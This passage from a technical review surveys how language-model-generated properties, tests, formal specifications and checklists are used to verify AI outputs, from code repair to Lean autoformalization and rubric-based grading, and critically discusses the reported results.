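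With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B in both roles, the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved rose from 64.4% to 76.5%, compared with 73.6% for the best competing repair method. With Claude Sonnet 4, it rose from 63.1% to 75.5%, compared with 72.8% for the best competitor. HumanEval left little room for improvement because Claude Sonnet 4 already solved 97.2% of the problems without help. All of these models are more than a year old, so newer models would start from higher scores and could well gain less.

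He and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B on LiveCodeBench:

| System | Problems solved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.4% | |
| + report the shortest failing input | 67.2% | +2.8 |
| + generated properties | 68.5% | +1.3 |
| + discard properties that fail public examples | 71.6% | +3.1 |
| + repeat for several rounds | 76.5% | +4.9 |

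Generated properties, once filtered, account for 4.4 of the 12.1 points. The rest comes from choosing a short counterexample and trying more than once, neither of which requires a property. Adding the parts in a different order would probably change this split. Unfiltered properties added only 1.3 points, and He and colleagues suspect that some of them contained hallucinations or logical flaws.

Some of the benefit comes from the wording of the feedback. In a separate experiment, the model received a description of each public test failure, either as a mismatch between actual and expected output or as a broken property. On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, one repair attempt raised the share solved from 28.1% to 32.0% with the mismatch description and to 36.2% with the property description. The public tests had already caught these failures, so the property helped only by giving the model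 a better explanation of what was wrong.

The inserted assertions also give a rough idea of how many errors the properties miss. Before any repair, 25.3% of programs gave a wrong answer without an error message. Adding the assertions reduced this to 12.6%, and nearly all the difference became assertion errors, while the share of passing programs stayed at 64.4%. The properties therefore seem to have caught about half of the silent errors with few false alarms, but a user who relied on them to accept or reject programs would still have accepted many wrong ones.

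The tester can be much weaker than the coding model. Qwen2.5-Coder solves only 31.8% of LiveCodeBench problems alone, but when it tested programs written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, the pair solved 74.9%. DeepSeek scored 1.6 points higher when it tested its own programs. He and colleagues take this to confirm that checking a program is simpler than writing it. That seems plausible, although the public examples and repeated attempts would help with any tester.

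### How many failures are real defects?

Competition problems come with hidden tests that show whether a repaired program works. Without such tests, when a program fails a generated property, someone has to find out whether the program or the property is wrong.

In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* (2026), Holloway, Wang and colleagues addressed this problem with a method called X-PBT. They ran model-written property-based tests on programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 that had passed the unit tests of two standard benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP+. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs failed. MBPP+ also has a larger private test suite, and 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that passed both suites still failed a property.

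One check on these failures was to rotate the models that wrote the properties, in case a model treats its own programs more leniently or more harshly than other models do. The failure rates stayed about the same. This rules out that bias as the explanation, but it can't show that the failures were defects in the programs, since several models may misread the same ambiguous task in the same way.

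The other check was a manual audit, in which 26% of the failures exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. A property that correctly exposes a bug in the reference solution is valid, so any program that fails it is also wrong. At least 26% of the audited failures were therefore real defects. The remaining 74% could include both false alarms and programs that were wrong where the reference was right, and the 26% figure doesn't separate them. If that 26% applied evenly to all models and both benchmarks, at least 0.7% to 4% of the programs that passed their unit tests would have a real defect. The true share lies between that and the reported 2.8% to 15.3%.

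The audit also helps explain how a wrong program can pass a large private test suite. If a benchmark takes its expected outputs from the reference solution, a program that makes the same mistake as the reference passes every test. A property that a model derives from the task description doesn't depend on the reference.

Bugs in reference solutions are not rare. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, ran an extended test suite on HumanEval's 164 published solutions, and 21 of them failed. They set aside 5 whose task descriptions were ambiguous, then had Claude Sonnet 4 write both property-based tests and unit tests for the other 16. Both kinds of test found the bug in nine solutions, and each kind found two bugs that the other missed, for a total of 13. Sixteen cases are too few to say much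 about the rates, and the comparison leaves out false alarms because Tanaka and colleagues removed invalid properties and wrong expected outputs beforehand. The results do suggest that the two kinds of test are worth combining.

Generated properties can also miss faulty programs. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025) applied the approach to two older models, StarCoder and CodeLlama. Between 18% and 23% of their programs failed the properties outright, and another 30% to 32% satisfied only some of them. But the properties omitted 9% to 13% of the tasks' constraints, so a program that violated one of those could pass. Li, Liu and colleagues similarly argue in *Beyond Superficial Tests* that model-written tests in general often run without trouble but check so little that they give a false sense of security.

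### Extracting a complete specification

Property-Generated Solver uses only a handful of conditions. In *Expecto*, Lee and Heo (2026) try to derive a full formal specification from the task description, one that only correct results satisfy. Their main example is a contest problem about a rectangular field with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, where some cells contain walls. A bomb destroys every wall in its row and column. The program must output whether one bomb can destroy all the walls and, if so, where to put it.

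Lee and Heo show what an earlier method produced for this task with two different prompts. With one, the model wrote a long condition containing two mistakes. With the other, it wrote only that if the program outputs "possible", the reported position must lie within certain bounds. A program that always outputs "impossible" satisfies this condition.

Expecto has the model work from the top down instead. The model first writes the overall condition, using names for parts that it has not defined yet. With $(r, c)$ for the cell that the program reports, the result is

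$$\text{possible} \Rightarrow \text{ValidPos}(r, c) \wedge \text{WipesAll}(r, c)$$

$$\neg\,\text{possible} \Rightarrow \forall (i, j):\ \text{ValidPos}(i, j) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{WipesAll}(i, j)$$

The model writes a short English description of each new name and later turns it into a formal definition. Defining "WipesAll" requires one more name, for whether a cell has a wall. The process ends when every name has a formal definition or the system runs out of attempts.

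After each step, Expecto checks the types and compares the unfinished specification with any examples in the task. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver treats undefined names as unknowns that could mean anything. Suppose the model defines a valid position by counting from zero, $0 \le r < n$ and $0 \le c < m$. In the task's example, the field is a single cell containing a wall, and the correct answer puts the bomb at (1, 1). The definition would then require $1 < 1$, which is false whatever the still-undefined "WipesAll" means, so Expecto rejects the definition at once and asks the model for another.

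But the check catches only errors that the examples expose. If the model had confused rows with columns and written $1 \le r \le m$ and $1 \le c \le n$, the one-cell example would not reveal the mistake, because $n$ and $m$ are both 1. On a field with two rows and three columns, that specification would reject a correct answer of (1, 3).

The finished specification also shows how checking effort depends on the answer. If the program outputs "possible", the checker scans the field once to confirm that every wall shares a row or column with the bomb. If it outputs "impossible", the checker has to try every cell, which solves the problem by brute force. That may take too long on a large field, but the condition is still much simpler to write than a fast program.

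On two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and APPS, Expecto produced 1.20 to 2.81 times as many correct specifications as methods that ask the model for the whole specification at once. On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, it produced 3.0 to 7.0 times as many correct specifications that detected the bug. These are large improvements, but users can't infer from these ratios how likely a given specification is to be right. If the baseline almost never succeeds, even a sevenfold gain can leave most bugs undetected.

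### Judging results without writing a property

*Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) presents TRAILS, which is designed for programs that come with no tests or examples. TRAILS shows a model the task description, one input and the program's output for that input, and asks whether the output is correct, without using a written property.

The model doesn't see the program. Tambon and Papadakis give an example of what can go wrong when it does. In a coin game between Alice and Bob, Alice moves first and should win from one starting position, but a faulty program answers "Bob". A model that read the program followed its logic and accepted it. When the model saw only the rules, the starting position and the answer "Bob", it found the mistake.

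To get a variety of inputs, TRAILS first has a model divide the task into scenarios (three in the experiments) and write up to three inputs for each. It runs the program on these inputs, collects a verdict on every output, and accepts the program if the share of "correct" verdicts is high enough. If the program crashes on an input, either could be at fault, so a model tries to repair the input, and TRAILS eventually discards the input if the crashes continue. This also discards evidence of a common kind of bug, such as crashing on an empty list. However, TRAILS does reject a program outright if it can't find working inputs for several scenarios in a row.

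Tambon and Papadakis tested three open-weight models of 24 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of contest problems, LiveCodeBench and CoCoClaNeL. They scored the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the truth and 0 for verdicts no better than chance. TRAILS scored up to 39% higher than the same models reading the program and reasoning step by step. It also beat HoarePrompt, which has a model track the program's state through the code. Tambon and Papadakis chose the acceptance threshold that worked best in their experiments, so a new user may get slightly worse results.

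Like the earlier rule of rejecting an answer only when it fails two properties, the threshold can accept a wrong program. If a program is wrong on one of nine inputs and the model judges all nine outputs correctly, the program scores 8/9 and passes any threshold below that. TRAILS also produces no written condition to inspect afterwards, only the model's explanation of each verdict. This makes it similar to the studies in Mughal and Bilal's review in which the model itself is the judge.

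### From Python libraries to compilers

The first study of whether models can write property-based tests was more modest. Vikram and colleagues began it in 2023 and later revised it to cover GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. They gave each model the documentation of 40 functions from ten Python libraries and asked for Hypothesis tests. For NumPy's `cumsum`, which computes running totals, GPT-4 wrote a test that the last total equals the sum of the array. This property would be invalid for floating-point numbers, because rounding can make the two differ, so GPT-4 followed the documentation's warning and made an exception for them.

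To see whether the tests checked the documented properties, Vikram and colleagues created versions of the functions that each broke one property, and counted how often a test detected the violation. The best model, GPT-4, covered 21% of the documented properties. Getting a test that ran without errors and made only true assertions took 2.4 attempts on average.

*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (October 2026) compares Vikram and colleagues' tool, Proptest-AI, with a newer one, Agentic-PBT, in which a coding agent reads the program's code and documentation, writes tests, runs them, and revises any whose failure it considers a false alarm. Both tools used Claude Opus 5 and, for comparison, a cheaper open-weight model. The targets were ten large programs, including the PostgreSQL database, the C compilers GCC and Clang, and the machine-learning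 library PyTorch. Most of them take a database query, a configuration file or a whole program as input, rather than a simple Python value.

False alarms remained common even with a current model. With Claude Opus 5, Agentic-PBT's tests produced 627 distinct failures and Proptest-AI's produced 1,298. Two of the researchers examined 30 failures from each tool and judged 9 of Agentic-PBT's (30%) and 4 of Proptest-AI's (13%) to be real defects, though the samples are too small to confirm that the tools differ. These rates are low partly because programs such as PostgreSQL and GCC have had decades of testing, and false alarms easily outnumber real defects when errors are rare, as in the earlier example of a model that is right 95% of the time. Failures from the same tests might be real defects much more often in programs that a model has just written.

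A longer search with Agentic-PBT still found real bugs. A model first discarded failures it judged to be false alarms, and the researchers then read each remaining candidate before reporting it. They filed 180 reports. Developers confirmed 109, of which 65 were new and 44 duplicated earlier reports by others. They rejected 3 and had not yet answered the other 68. Of the 180 reports, 24 described crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. The other 156 described wrong results, which nobody would notice without some idea of the correct result.

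One of these was in the database ArangoDB, whose `SUBSTITUTE` function replaces every occurrence of one piece of text with another. The agent's test required the same result as Python's replacement function. The results matched until the test tried an empty text, for which ArangoDB returned "null" and a warning instead of an empty text. The developers merged a fix the next day.

The documentation supplied the property for 78% of the tests, but a documented property can still take a lot of work to check. For example, the manual for cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times, explains which times a schedule such as `*/2` in the day-of-the-week field stands for. To check this, the agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual's rules and compared its list of times with cronie's. Such a model is a second program that can have its own errors, but in this case it was right and revealed a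 bug in cronie, which listed a job for midnight on a Monday when the job should have run only on Sundays, Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays.

Some properties concern behavior that the program doesn't show. The same manual explains which lines of a schedule file define settings and which define jobs, but cronie never prints how it read a line. To find out, the agent used a limit of 1,000 settings per file. It wrote 1,000 settings and then the line in question. If cronie reported an error, it had read the line as a setting, and if it accepted the file, it had read the line as a job.

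## Executable properties for answers that are not programs

Most requests to a language model ask for something that a tester can't run, such as a 200-word email or the name of an object in a photo. The tester then has only one answer to judge, which rules out property-based testing. Code can still test the answer itself. A line of Python can count the words in the email, but no short program can tell whether the email is polite or whether the object is a microwave.

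### Testing an answer about a picture

In visual programming, a language model answers a question about a picture by writing a short program, which calls vision models to find objects or answer simpler questions. If the program crashes, ViperGPT, a system from 2023, puts the whole question to a vision model instead. If the program runs but returns a wrong answer, nothing catches the mistake. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *PropTest*, therefore had a language model write tests of the answer before another call wrote the program. For the question "What appliance is above the bananas?", the tests amount to this:

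```python
assert isinstance(result, str)                  # text, not a number
assert len(result.split()) in [1, 2]            # one or two words
assert "yes" in llm_query(f"Is {result} a type of appliance?")
```

The property generator receives the question but not the picture. The system shows the generated tests to the model that writes the program. It then runs the program and applies the tests to the program's answer. If the answer fails, the system discards it and sends the question directly to the vision model.

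Suppose the photo shows a microwave. A whole sentence fails the second test, and "banana" fails the third. But "toaster" passes all three, as does any other appliance whose name is one or two words. Tests that check only an answer's type are weakest on yes/no questions, where the only wrong answer has the same type as the right one. Similarly, when a question asks whether a soccer player is female or male, the generated test accepts either word, so it can't catch a program that picks the wrong one.

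Koo and colleagues used two sets of questions about pictures, GQA and A-OKVQA, and two sets of descriptions, RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, for which the program has to locate the object described. With Llama3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, PropTest scored 6.0 points higher than ViperGPT on GQA, 4.9 higher on A-OKVQA and 7.1 higher on RefCOCO+. They also measured what happened when the programming model saw the tests but the system never ran them:

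| Dataset | Vision model alone | Tests shown but not run | Tests shown and run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 42.4% | 45.8% | 46.1% |
| A-OKVQA | 45.1% | 47.3% | 48.1% |
| RefCOCO | 55.0% | 63.8% | 64.4% |
| RefCOCO+ | 52.2% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Running the tests added less than a point on every dataset. On GQA, it accounted for 0.3 of the 6.0 points gained over ViperGPT. The tests seem to have helped mainly by specifying what kind of answer the programming model should return.

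The rejection rates support the same conclusion. On GQA, more than half of the programs' answers were wrong, but the tests rejected only about 8% of all the programs' answers. Koo and colleagues also ran the tests on the reference answers, and the tests rejected 8.3% of those. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the programs may have answered the easier questions correctly, but the gap would be much larger if the tests separated right answers from wrong ones well.

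For the location tasks, the tests can examine the picture. Given "the player facing right with hand up", they use a vision model to check whether the selected region contains a player, whether the player faces right, and so on. These stricter tests also produced more false alarms, rejecting 11.0% of the correct regions on RefCOCO and 15.2% on RefCOCO+. The program and its tests call many of the same vision models, so a model that confuses left with right can cause errors in both.

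### Checking whether a response follows instructions

Code is better at checking instructions about the form of a response, because it can determine whether a response follows an instruction such as "write at least 400 words". In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wrote such checks by hand for 25 types of instruction, including length, required or forbidden words, and formats such as a given number of bullet points. Their benchmark, IFEval, contains 541 prompts and takes the middle course described earlier, with one reviewed check for each type of instruction.

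Even these simple checks make mistakes. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting symbols make an exact comparison fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a second, "loose" score, which accepts a response if any of eight versions of it passes, including versions without bold or italic marks, without the first line, or without the last. The loose score wrongly rejects fewer responses, but it also accepts some that break the instruction. With a limit of 50 words, a 60-word response passes if its first line has 15 words, since the other lines have only 45. The choice of score made a fairly small difference to the results. GPT-4, as of November 2023, followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one.

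Twenty-five types cover few of the instructions that people give. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AutoIF, in which a model writes new instructions and several Python functions to check each one. Since nobody reviews the functions, the model also writes test cases, which are sample responses paired with the verdict a correct function should return. AutoIF keeps a function only if it returns the expected verdict on more than half of the test cases, and keeps a test case only if more than half of the functions return its expected verdict.

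Their own example of an instruction is to keep the response under 20 characters. Suppose that the model writes three functions and three test cases for it:

| Test case | `len(r) < 20` | `len(r) <= 20` | `len(r.split()) < 20` | Functions that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes." (should pass) | agrees | agrees | agrees | 3 of 3 |
| 30 characters, five words (should fail) | agrees | agrees | disagrees | 2 of 3 |
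| exactly 20 characters (should fail) | agrees | disagrees | disagrees | 1 of 3 |
| Cases on which the function agrees | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | |

AutoIF's majority vote discards the third function, which makes the uncommon mistake of counting words instead of characters. But it also discards the last test case, the only one that exposes the mistake in the second function. AutoIF keeps the second function because a majority vote can preserve common mistakes.

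The next filter, back-translation, has the model describe each function in words. A smaller model then compares the description with the original instruction, and AutoIF drops the pair if the two contradict each other. The model would probably describe the second function as "use at most 20 characters". Anything under 20 is also at most 20, so there is no contradiction and the function passes this filter too. In this case, AutoIF still rejects a 20-character response, because it requires more than half of the remaining functions to pass a response and exactly half pass this one.

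Dong and colleagues reported the filters' effect on a model trained with the resulting data, but not how often the surviving functions are wrong. By the loose score, Qwen2-7B followed all the instructions in 43.6% of IFEval prompts before this training, 46.6% after it, and 44.4% when the data was made without any of the filters. Using a stronger model to write the data made a larger difference. When GPT-4 replaced Qwen2-72B, the trained model reached 59.5%, though GPT-4 probably wrote better responses as well as better checks.

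AutoIF drops any instruction for which it can't find a working check, so it can't handle instructions like "use a friendly tone". In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) use generated code to check length, format and keywords, and have a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judge everything else. They first compared checking methods on pairs of responses, one of which broke an instruction. The table shows how often each method picked the better response.

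| Method | Length, format, keywords | Style, content | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Model only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code and model | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Choosing at random would pick the better response half the time, so a score of 13.2% presumably means that most of those comparisons ended in ties and that ties counted as failures. Dividing the work clearly helps, since QwQ-32B is about half as accurate as code on the first kind of instruction. Peng and colleagues checked the generated functions by hand and found almost no errors, which is plausible for code that counts words or looks for a keyword. They then used the combined checks to train Tülu 3 SFT, and its strict score on IFEval rose from 68.4% to 84.5%.

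Another way to improve model-written checks is to correct them against answers already labelled right or wrong. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) does this for a whole task at once. A model writes a set of Python checks, then repeatedly revises them using examples of wrong answers they accepted and right answers they rejected. The result is a single set of one to six functions for, say, all competition mathematics problems, so it is closer to a global specification than to input-specific properties.

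They scored the checks with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 100 for checks that make no mistakes. Across four benchmarks and five recent models, the first versions scored between 26 and 57. The revised versions scored between 38 and 96, although these scores appear to come from the same labelled answers that guided the revisions. The improvement could disappear when the tested model changed. GPT-5.4's checks for function calls went from 30.1 to 85.1 on calls written by GPT-4.1, but stayed at 49.7 on calls written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

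Some instructions are conditional, and requiring the response to pass every check would then be wrong. If a user writes "if you recommend a restaurant, give its address or phone number", a response that recommends no restaurant needs neither. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, have a model extract the separate conditions and write a logical formula that connects them, which here would be

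$$\text{restaurant} \Rightarrow (\text{address} \vee \text{phone})$$

A model writes code for each condition that code can decide and a short prompt for each of the others. An SMT solver then combines the verdicts according to the formula. If the code for a condition crashes, the model gets three attempts to fix it, and if those fail, a model judges that condition directly. Su and colleagues report that this method works considerably better than asking a model to judge the whole response at once, and the method also identifies the condition that failed.

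The solver applies the formula without error, but the formula may not match the instruction. A model might translate "reply in French or German" as "French ∨ German". In logic, "or" includes the case where both are true, so a reply that gives every sentence in both languages satisfies the formula, even though the user probably wanted only one language.

### Translating a question into a formal statement

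The same problem arises in autoformalization, where a model translates a mathematical question into the language of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle that checks every step of a formal proof. An early example, *Don't Trust: Verify* (2024), had a model translate both the problem and its proposed solutions into Isabelle's language, and rejected solutions whose translations contradicted themselves or the problem. The survey *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) describes translating questions of logic into first-order logic instead.

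Once the formal statement includes the proposed answer, the statement is shown to be true if the proof assistant accepts a proof of it, and false if the assistant accepts a proof of its negation. Often the search finds neither proof. This doesn't show whether the answer is right or wrong, because the search may have been too weak.

A proof guarantees only the formal statement. Suppose a user asks, "If I cut a 7-metre rope into 2 equal pieces, how long is each piece?", and the model answers "3 metres". Translating this into Lean as `7 / 2 = 3` looks reasonable, and Lean accepts a one-word proof of it:

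```lean
example : 7 / 2 = 3 := rfl
```

Lean treats 7 and 2 as natural numbers by default, and its division of natural numbers discards the remainder. The theorem is therefore true, but it corresponds to a different question, such as how many pairs one can make from 7 socks. If the translation had specified real numbers, the statement would be false and could not be proved.

Natural numbers cause a worse problem in the question "What number plus 5 gives 0?" The correct answer is −5. Suppose the model answers 100, and the translation again uses natural numbers:

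```lean
example (x : ℕ) (h : x + 5 = 0) : x = 100 := by omega
```

Lean accepts this proof too, because no natural number satisfies x + 5 = 0, and anything follows from an impossible assumption. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. With the same translation, Lean would also accept a proof that the answer is 7 or a proof that it is 1,000,000.

Either mistake lets wrong answers pass the formal statement, even when the checker works perfectly. A reviewer can easily look for these errors by calculating 7/2 separately and comparing it with the formal result, or by testing whether the assumptions can all hold together. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, combine numerical and vacuity checks with a language model's review of the translation. On three labelled datasets, their method accepted a smaller share of incorrect translations than any other they compared, and it caught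 errors that language-model judges had missed. Experts who reviewed the results also found mistranslations in existing datasets and mistakes in the source material. Published measurements of fidelity can therefore be wrong because some of the translations they treat as correct are not.

*Safe* (2025) checks a model's reasoning by translating it into Lean one step at a time, which leaves less to get wrong in each translation. If the model transforms one inequality into another, the first becomes the assumption and the second becomes the statement to prove. The step from −3x > 6 to x > −2 has no proof, because dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality. But every step can pass even if the model misread the question, for example by starting with "more than 6" when the question said "at least 6".

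### Conditions that change with each image

Some neural networks output numbers instead of text, such as the position of a nose in a photo. A condition on such an output may also have to change with the input, since the nose must lie within the face and the face is in a different place in each photo. *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues, 2020) presents ConstraintNet, a network that can't violate such a condition. The network receives the permitted region along with the photo, and its last layer converts the earlier layers' output into a point within that region.

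For a triangle with corners $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, the earlier layers produce three numbers. A standard function, the softmax, converts them into three positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the corners:

$$\hat{y} = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + w_3 v_3$$

If the triangle's corners are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) and their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the output is (1, 1). Any other positive weights that add up to 1 also give a point inside the triangle, so the guarantee holds however badly the network has learned, and no separate check is necessary.

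The region has to come from another source, and Brosowsky and colleagues suggest a human expert, a set of rules or a second neural network. An invalid condition does more harm in ConstraintNet than in a check on a finished output. If a face detector draws its box around the wrong part of the photo, an ordinary check would raise a false alarm about a correct position, which somebody could investigate, whereas ConstraintNet can't output that position. One of their conditions, that the eyes are above the nose, would also rule out the correct positions in a photo of someone doing a handstand.

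In *Talking with Verifiers*, Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026) turn a plain-language requirement into conditions for individual images. Their example is that an image classifier should still identify a bird correctly when something covers its beak. Neural network verifiers are programs that can prove a network's prediction stays the same under every permitted change to an image, or find a change that alters it. But their input must specify exactly which pixels may change, and the beak is in a different place in each image.

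Their system works in three stages. A language model reads the requirement and extracts an object, "bird beak", and an operation, "occlude". An object detector finds the beak in the image and draws a box around it. The system then writes the condition for that image $x$, where $B(x)$ is the set of all images that result from masking the box and $N$ is the classifier:

$$\forall x' \in B(x):\ N(x') = N(x)$$

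The user asked for a correct prediction, but this condition only requires the prediction to stay the same. If the classifier mistakes a crow for a raven and still does so with the beak covered, the condition holds. The classifier in the experiments was right on 74.6% of images, so this could affect about a quarter of them. However, without knowing the bird's true species, the system can require only that the prediction not change.

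Elboher and colleagues checked by hand how faithful each stage was. The language models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the right object 85% to 98% of the time and the right operation 95% to 100% of the time. The detector did much worse on the bird images, where its best settings located the object correctly in 55% of cases. In the other 45%, a proof would have concerned the wrong part of the picture. At least one of the four combinations of settings succeeded in 83% of cases, but the system cannot identify which one. The procedure therefore has the user approve the detector's box before the verifier runs. Confirming that a box surrounds a beak takes about a second and is far easier than reading a formula over thousands of pixels.

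## Checklists and rubrics written for each request

When code can't check a condition, a property generator can write it as a sentence, such as "Does the email apologize for the late delivery?", and a language model can read the email and answer. A rubric is a set of plain-language properties for one request, often with weights, and a checklist is a rubric whose properties are all yes/no questions.

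*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), by Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, includes an example in which the request is to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Under the generated checklist, the response should be in Spanish and should be an accurate and complete translation. Two responses, a good translation and a jumble of fragments from several languages, are scored from 0 to 100.

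| Method | Good translation | Jumble |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives one overall score | 100 | 100 |
| Code checks the checklist | 100 | 100 |
| The same model checks the checklist | 95.2 | 0 |

The code could not detect a bad translation, and the model missed it until it was asked a specific question. The researchers picked this example to illustrate their method, so it shows only that such differences occur.

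Writing properties as sentences also adds a source of error. If a property is code, a wrong verdict means that the property itself is wrong, but if it is a sentence, the model that applies it can also make a mistake. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a generated rubric for a chemistry question that asks, among other things, how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word doesn't exist and is presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", but the rubric requires the response to explain how immulcifiers modify solubility and labels this item important. A response that said the term was unknown would fail the item, and one that explained emulsifiers instead might pass or fail depending on how the checking model interprets the sentence.

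Model checkers can also be inconsistent. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare responses in pairs to see how often the judge preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Depending on which three models wrote the responses, this happened for 4% to 8% of instructions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and for 21% to 23% with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. A checklist that gives each response its own score can't produce such a cycle, but a model may still answer the same question differently when asked again. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore ask for each score 25 times and take the average. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes that the model makes every time.

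### Direct and contrastive generation

The simplest way to get a checklist is to show a model the request and ask for one. TICK, a method from 2024, works this way. Its prompt specifies two to eight questions, according to *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025), which reused the prompt. TICK also lets a model improve its own response over several rounds by checking it against the list.

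Viswanathan and colleagues worry that this direct method may only restate the request as questions. For "write a polite email apologizing for the late delivery", a model might generate the questions "Is the email polite?" and "Does it apologize for the late delivery?" Both questions are valid, but neither would catch an email that promises a refund nobody authorized.

Their alternative is to look at some responses first. Four small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, respond to the request, producing responses of varying quality. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then reads them, lists the ways a response could fail, and weights each one from 0 to 100. If one of the small models had promised a refund, the large model could add a question about that to the checklist. Methods like this are called contrastive, because the questions come from comparing better and worse responses.

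Contrastive generation depends on what the candidates contain. If none of the four promises a refund, comparing them doesn't make the generator more likely to write a check for refund promises. The comparison can also lead to an invalid property. If the better candidates all happen to be long, the generator may add a requirement that the email have at least 200 words.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared the two methods on InFoBench, a benchmark of 500 instructions. They rated the checklists for 50 of the easier instructions by hand, and GPT-4o rated the checklists for all 500.

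| Quality | By hand: direct | By hand: contrastive | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from the request | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| One point per question | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Judged the better checklist | 38.0% | 56.0% | 40.6% | 51.2% |

Both comparisons favored the contrastive checklists overall, but their results differed on comprehensiveness, which matters most for misses. There, the contrastive checklists were 8 points ahead in the human ratings and 4.4 points behind in GPT-4o's. The direct checklists did slightly better on validity (the first row) in both comparisons, as one might expect if candidates sometimes suggest conditions that the request doesn't contain.

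Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, a software library that reimplements published methods, place these two methods in a classification of five:

| Class | Source of the questions | One checklist covers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The request, sometimes with a reference answer | One request |
| Contrastive | Differences between candidate responses | One request |
| Inductive | Comments from users or reviewers, generalized | A whole dataset |
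| Deductive | Qualities that experts defined, such as fluency, split into questions | A whole dataset |
| Interactive | People and models thinking aloud as they evaluate | A whole dataset |

Only direct and contrastive generation produce properties specific to each input. The other three produce something closer to a global specification, which people can review once. *CheckEval* (2024), the library's example of the deductive class, reports that splitting qualities into yes/no questions raised the average agreement between evaluator models by 0.45.

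Zhou and Tan tested their versions of TICK and of a contrastive method on 100 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a dataset that records which response in each pair is preferred. GPT-5-mini wrote the checklists and GPT-5 applied them. With TICK, the preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs, the rejected response scored higher in 10, and 15 were ties. With the contrastive method, the counts were 70, 16 and 14. A difference this small on 100 pairs is only weak evidence that TICK is better.

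They also tried four of the classes on authors' replies to peer reviews, using 100 pairs of a review and a reply from a machine-learning conference. Checklists written for the whole dataset predicted whether the reviewer would change the rating better than checklists written for each input. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the deductive checklist scored 0.668 and the inductive one 0.630, compared with 0.587 for direct and 0.531 for contrastive generation. None of the four was a strong predictor. Replies to reviews resemble one another far more than requests to a general assistant do, and a single reviewed specification seemed the better choice earlier for inputs that are alike.

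### Generators that see a reference answer

Several methods in this literature give the generator a reference answer, so the resulting rubric can contain that answer. One question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents, and the generated rubric includes an item requiring the response to recommend that amount. A checker that applies this item is comparing the response with part of the reference answer.

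This may be a good way to grade open-ended answers, but it can't help a user whose question nobody has answered yet. The table separates the methods on this point. The entries for TICK, RocketEval and the two checklist methods of Viswanathan and colleagues follow Zhou and Tan's description of the pipelines. *RocketEval* is by Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025). *Knowledge-to-Verification* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training models in law, medicine and agriculture.

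| Method | Generation | Generator sees a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| TICK | Direct | No |
| RocketEval | Direct | Yes |
| Viswanathan and colleagues, direct | Direct | Yes |
| Viswanathan and colleagues, contrastive | Contrastive | Yes |
| The same, reduced to candidates only | Contrastive | No |
| Gunjal and colleagues, main experiments | Direct | Yes |
| Yuan and colleagues | Direct | Yes |

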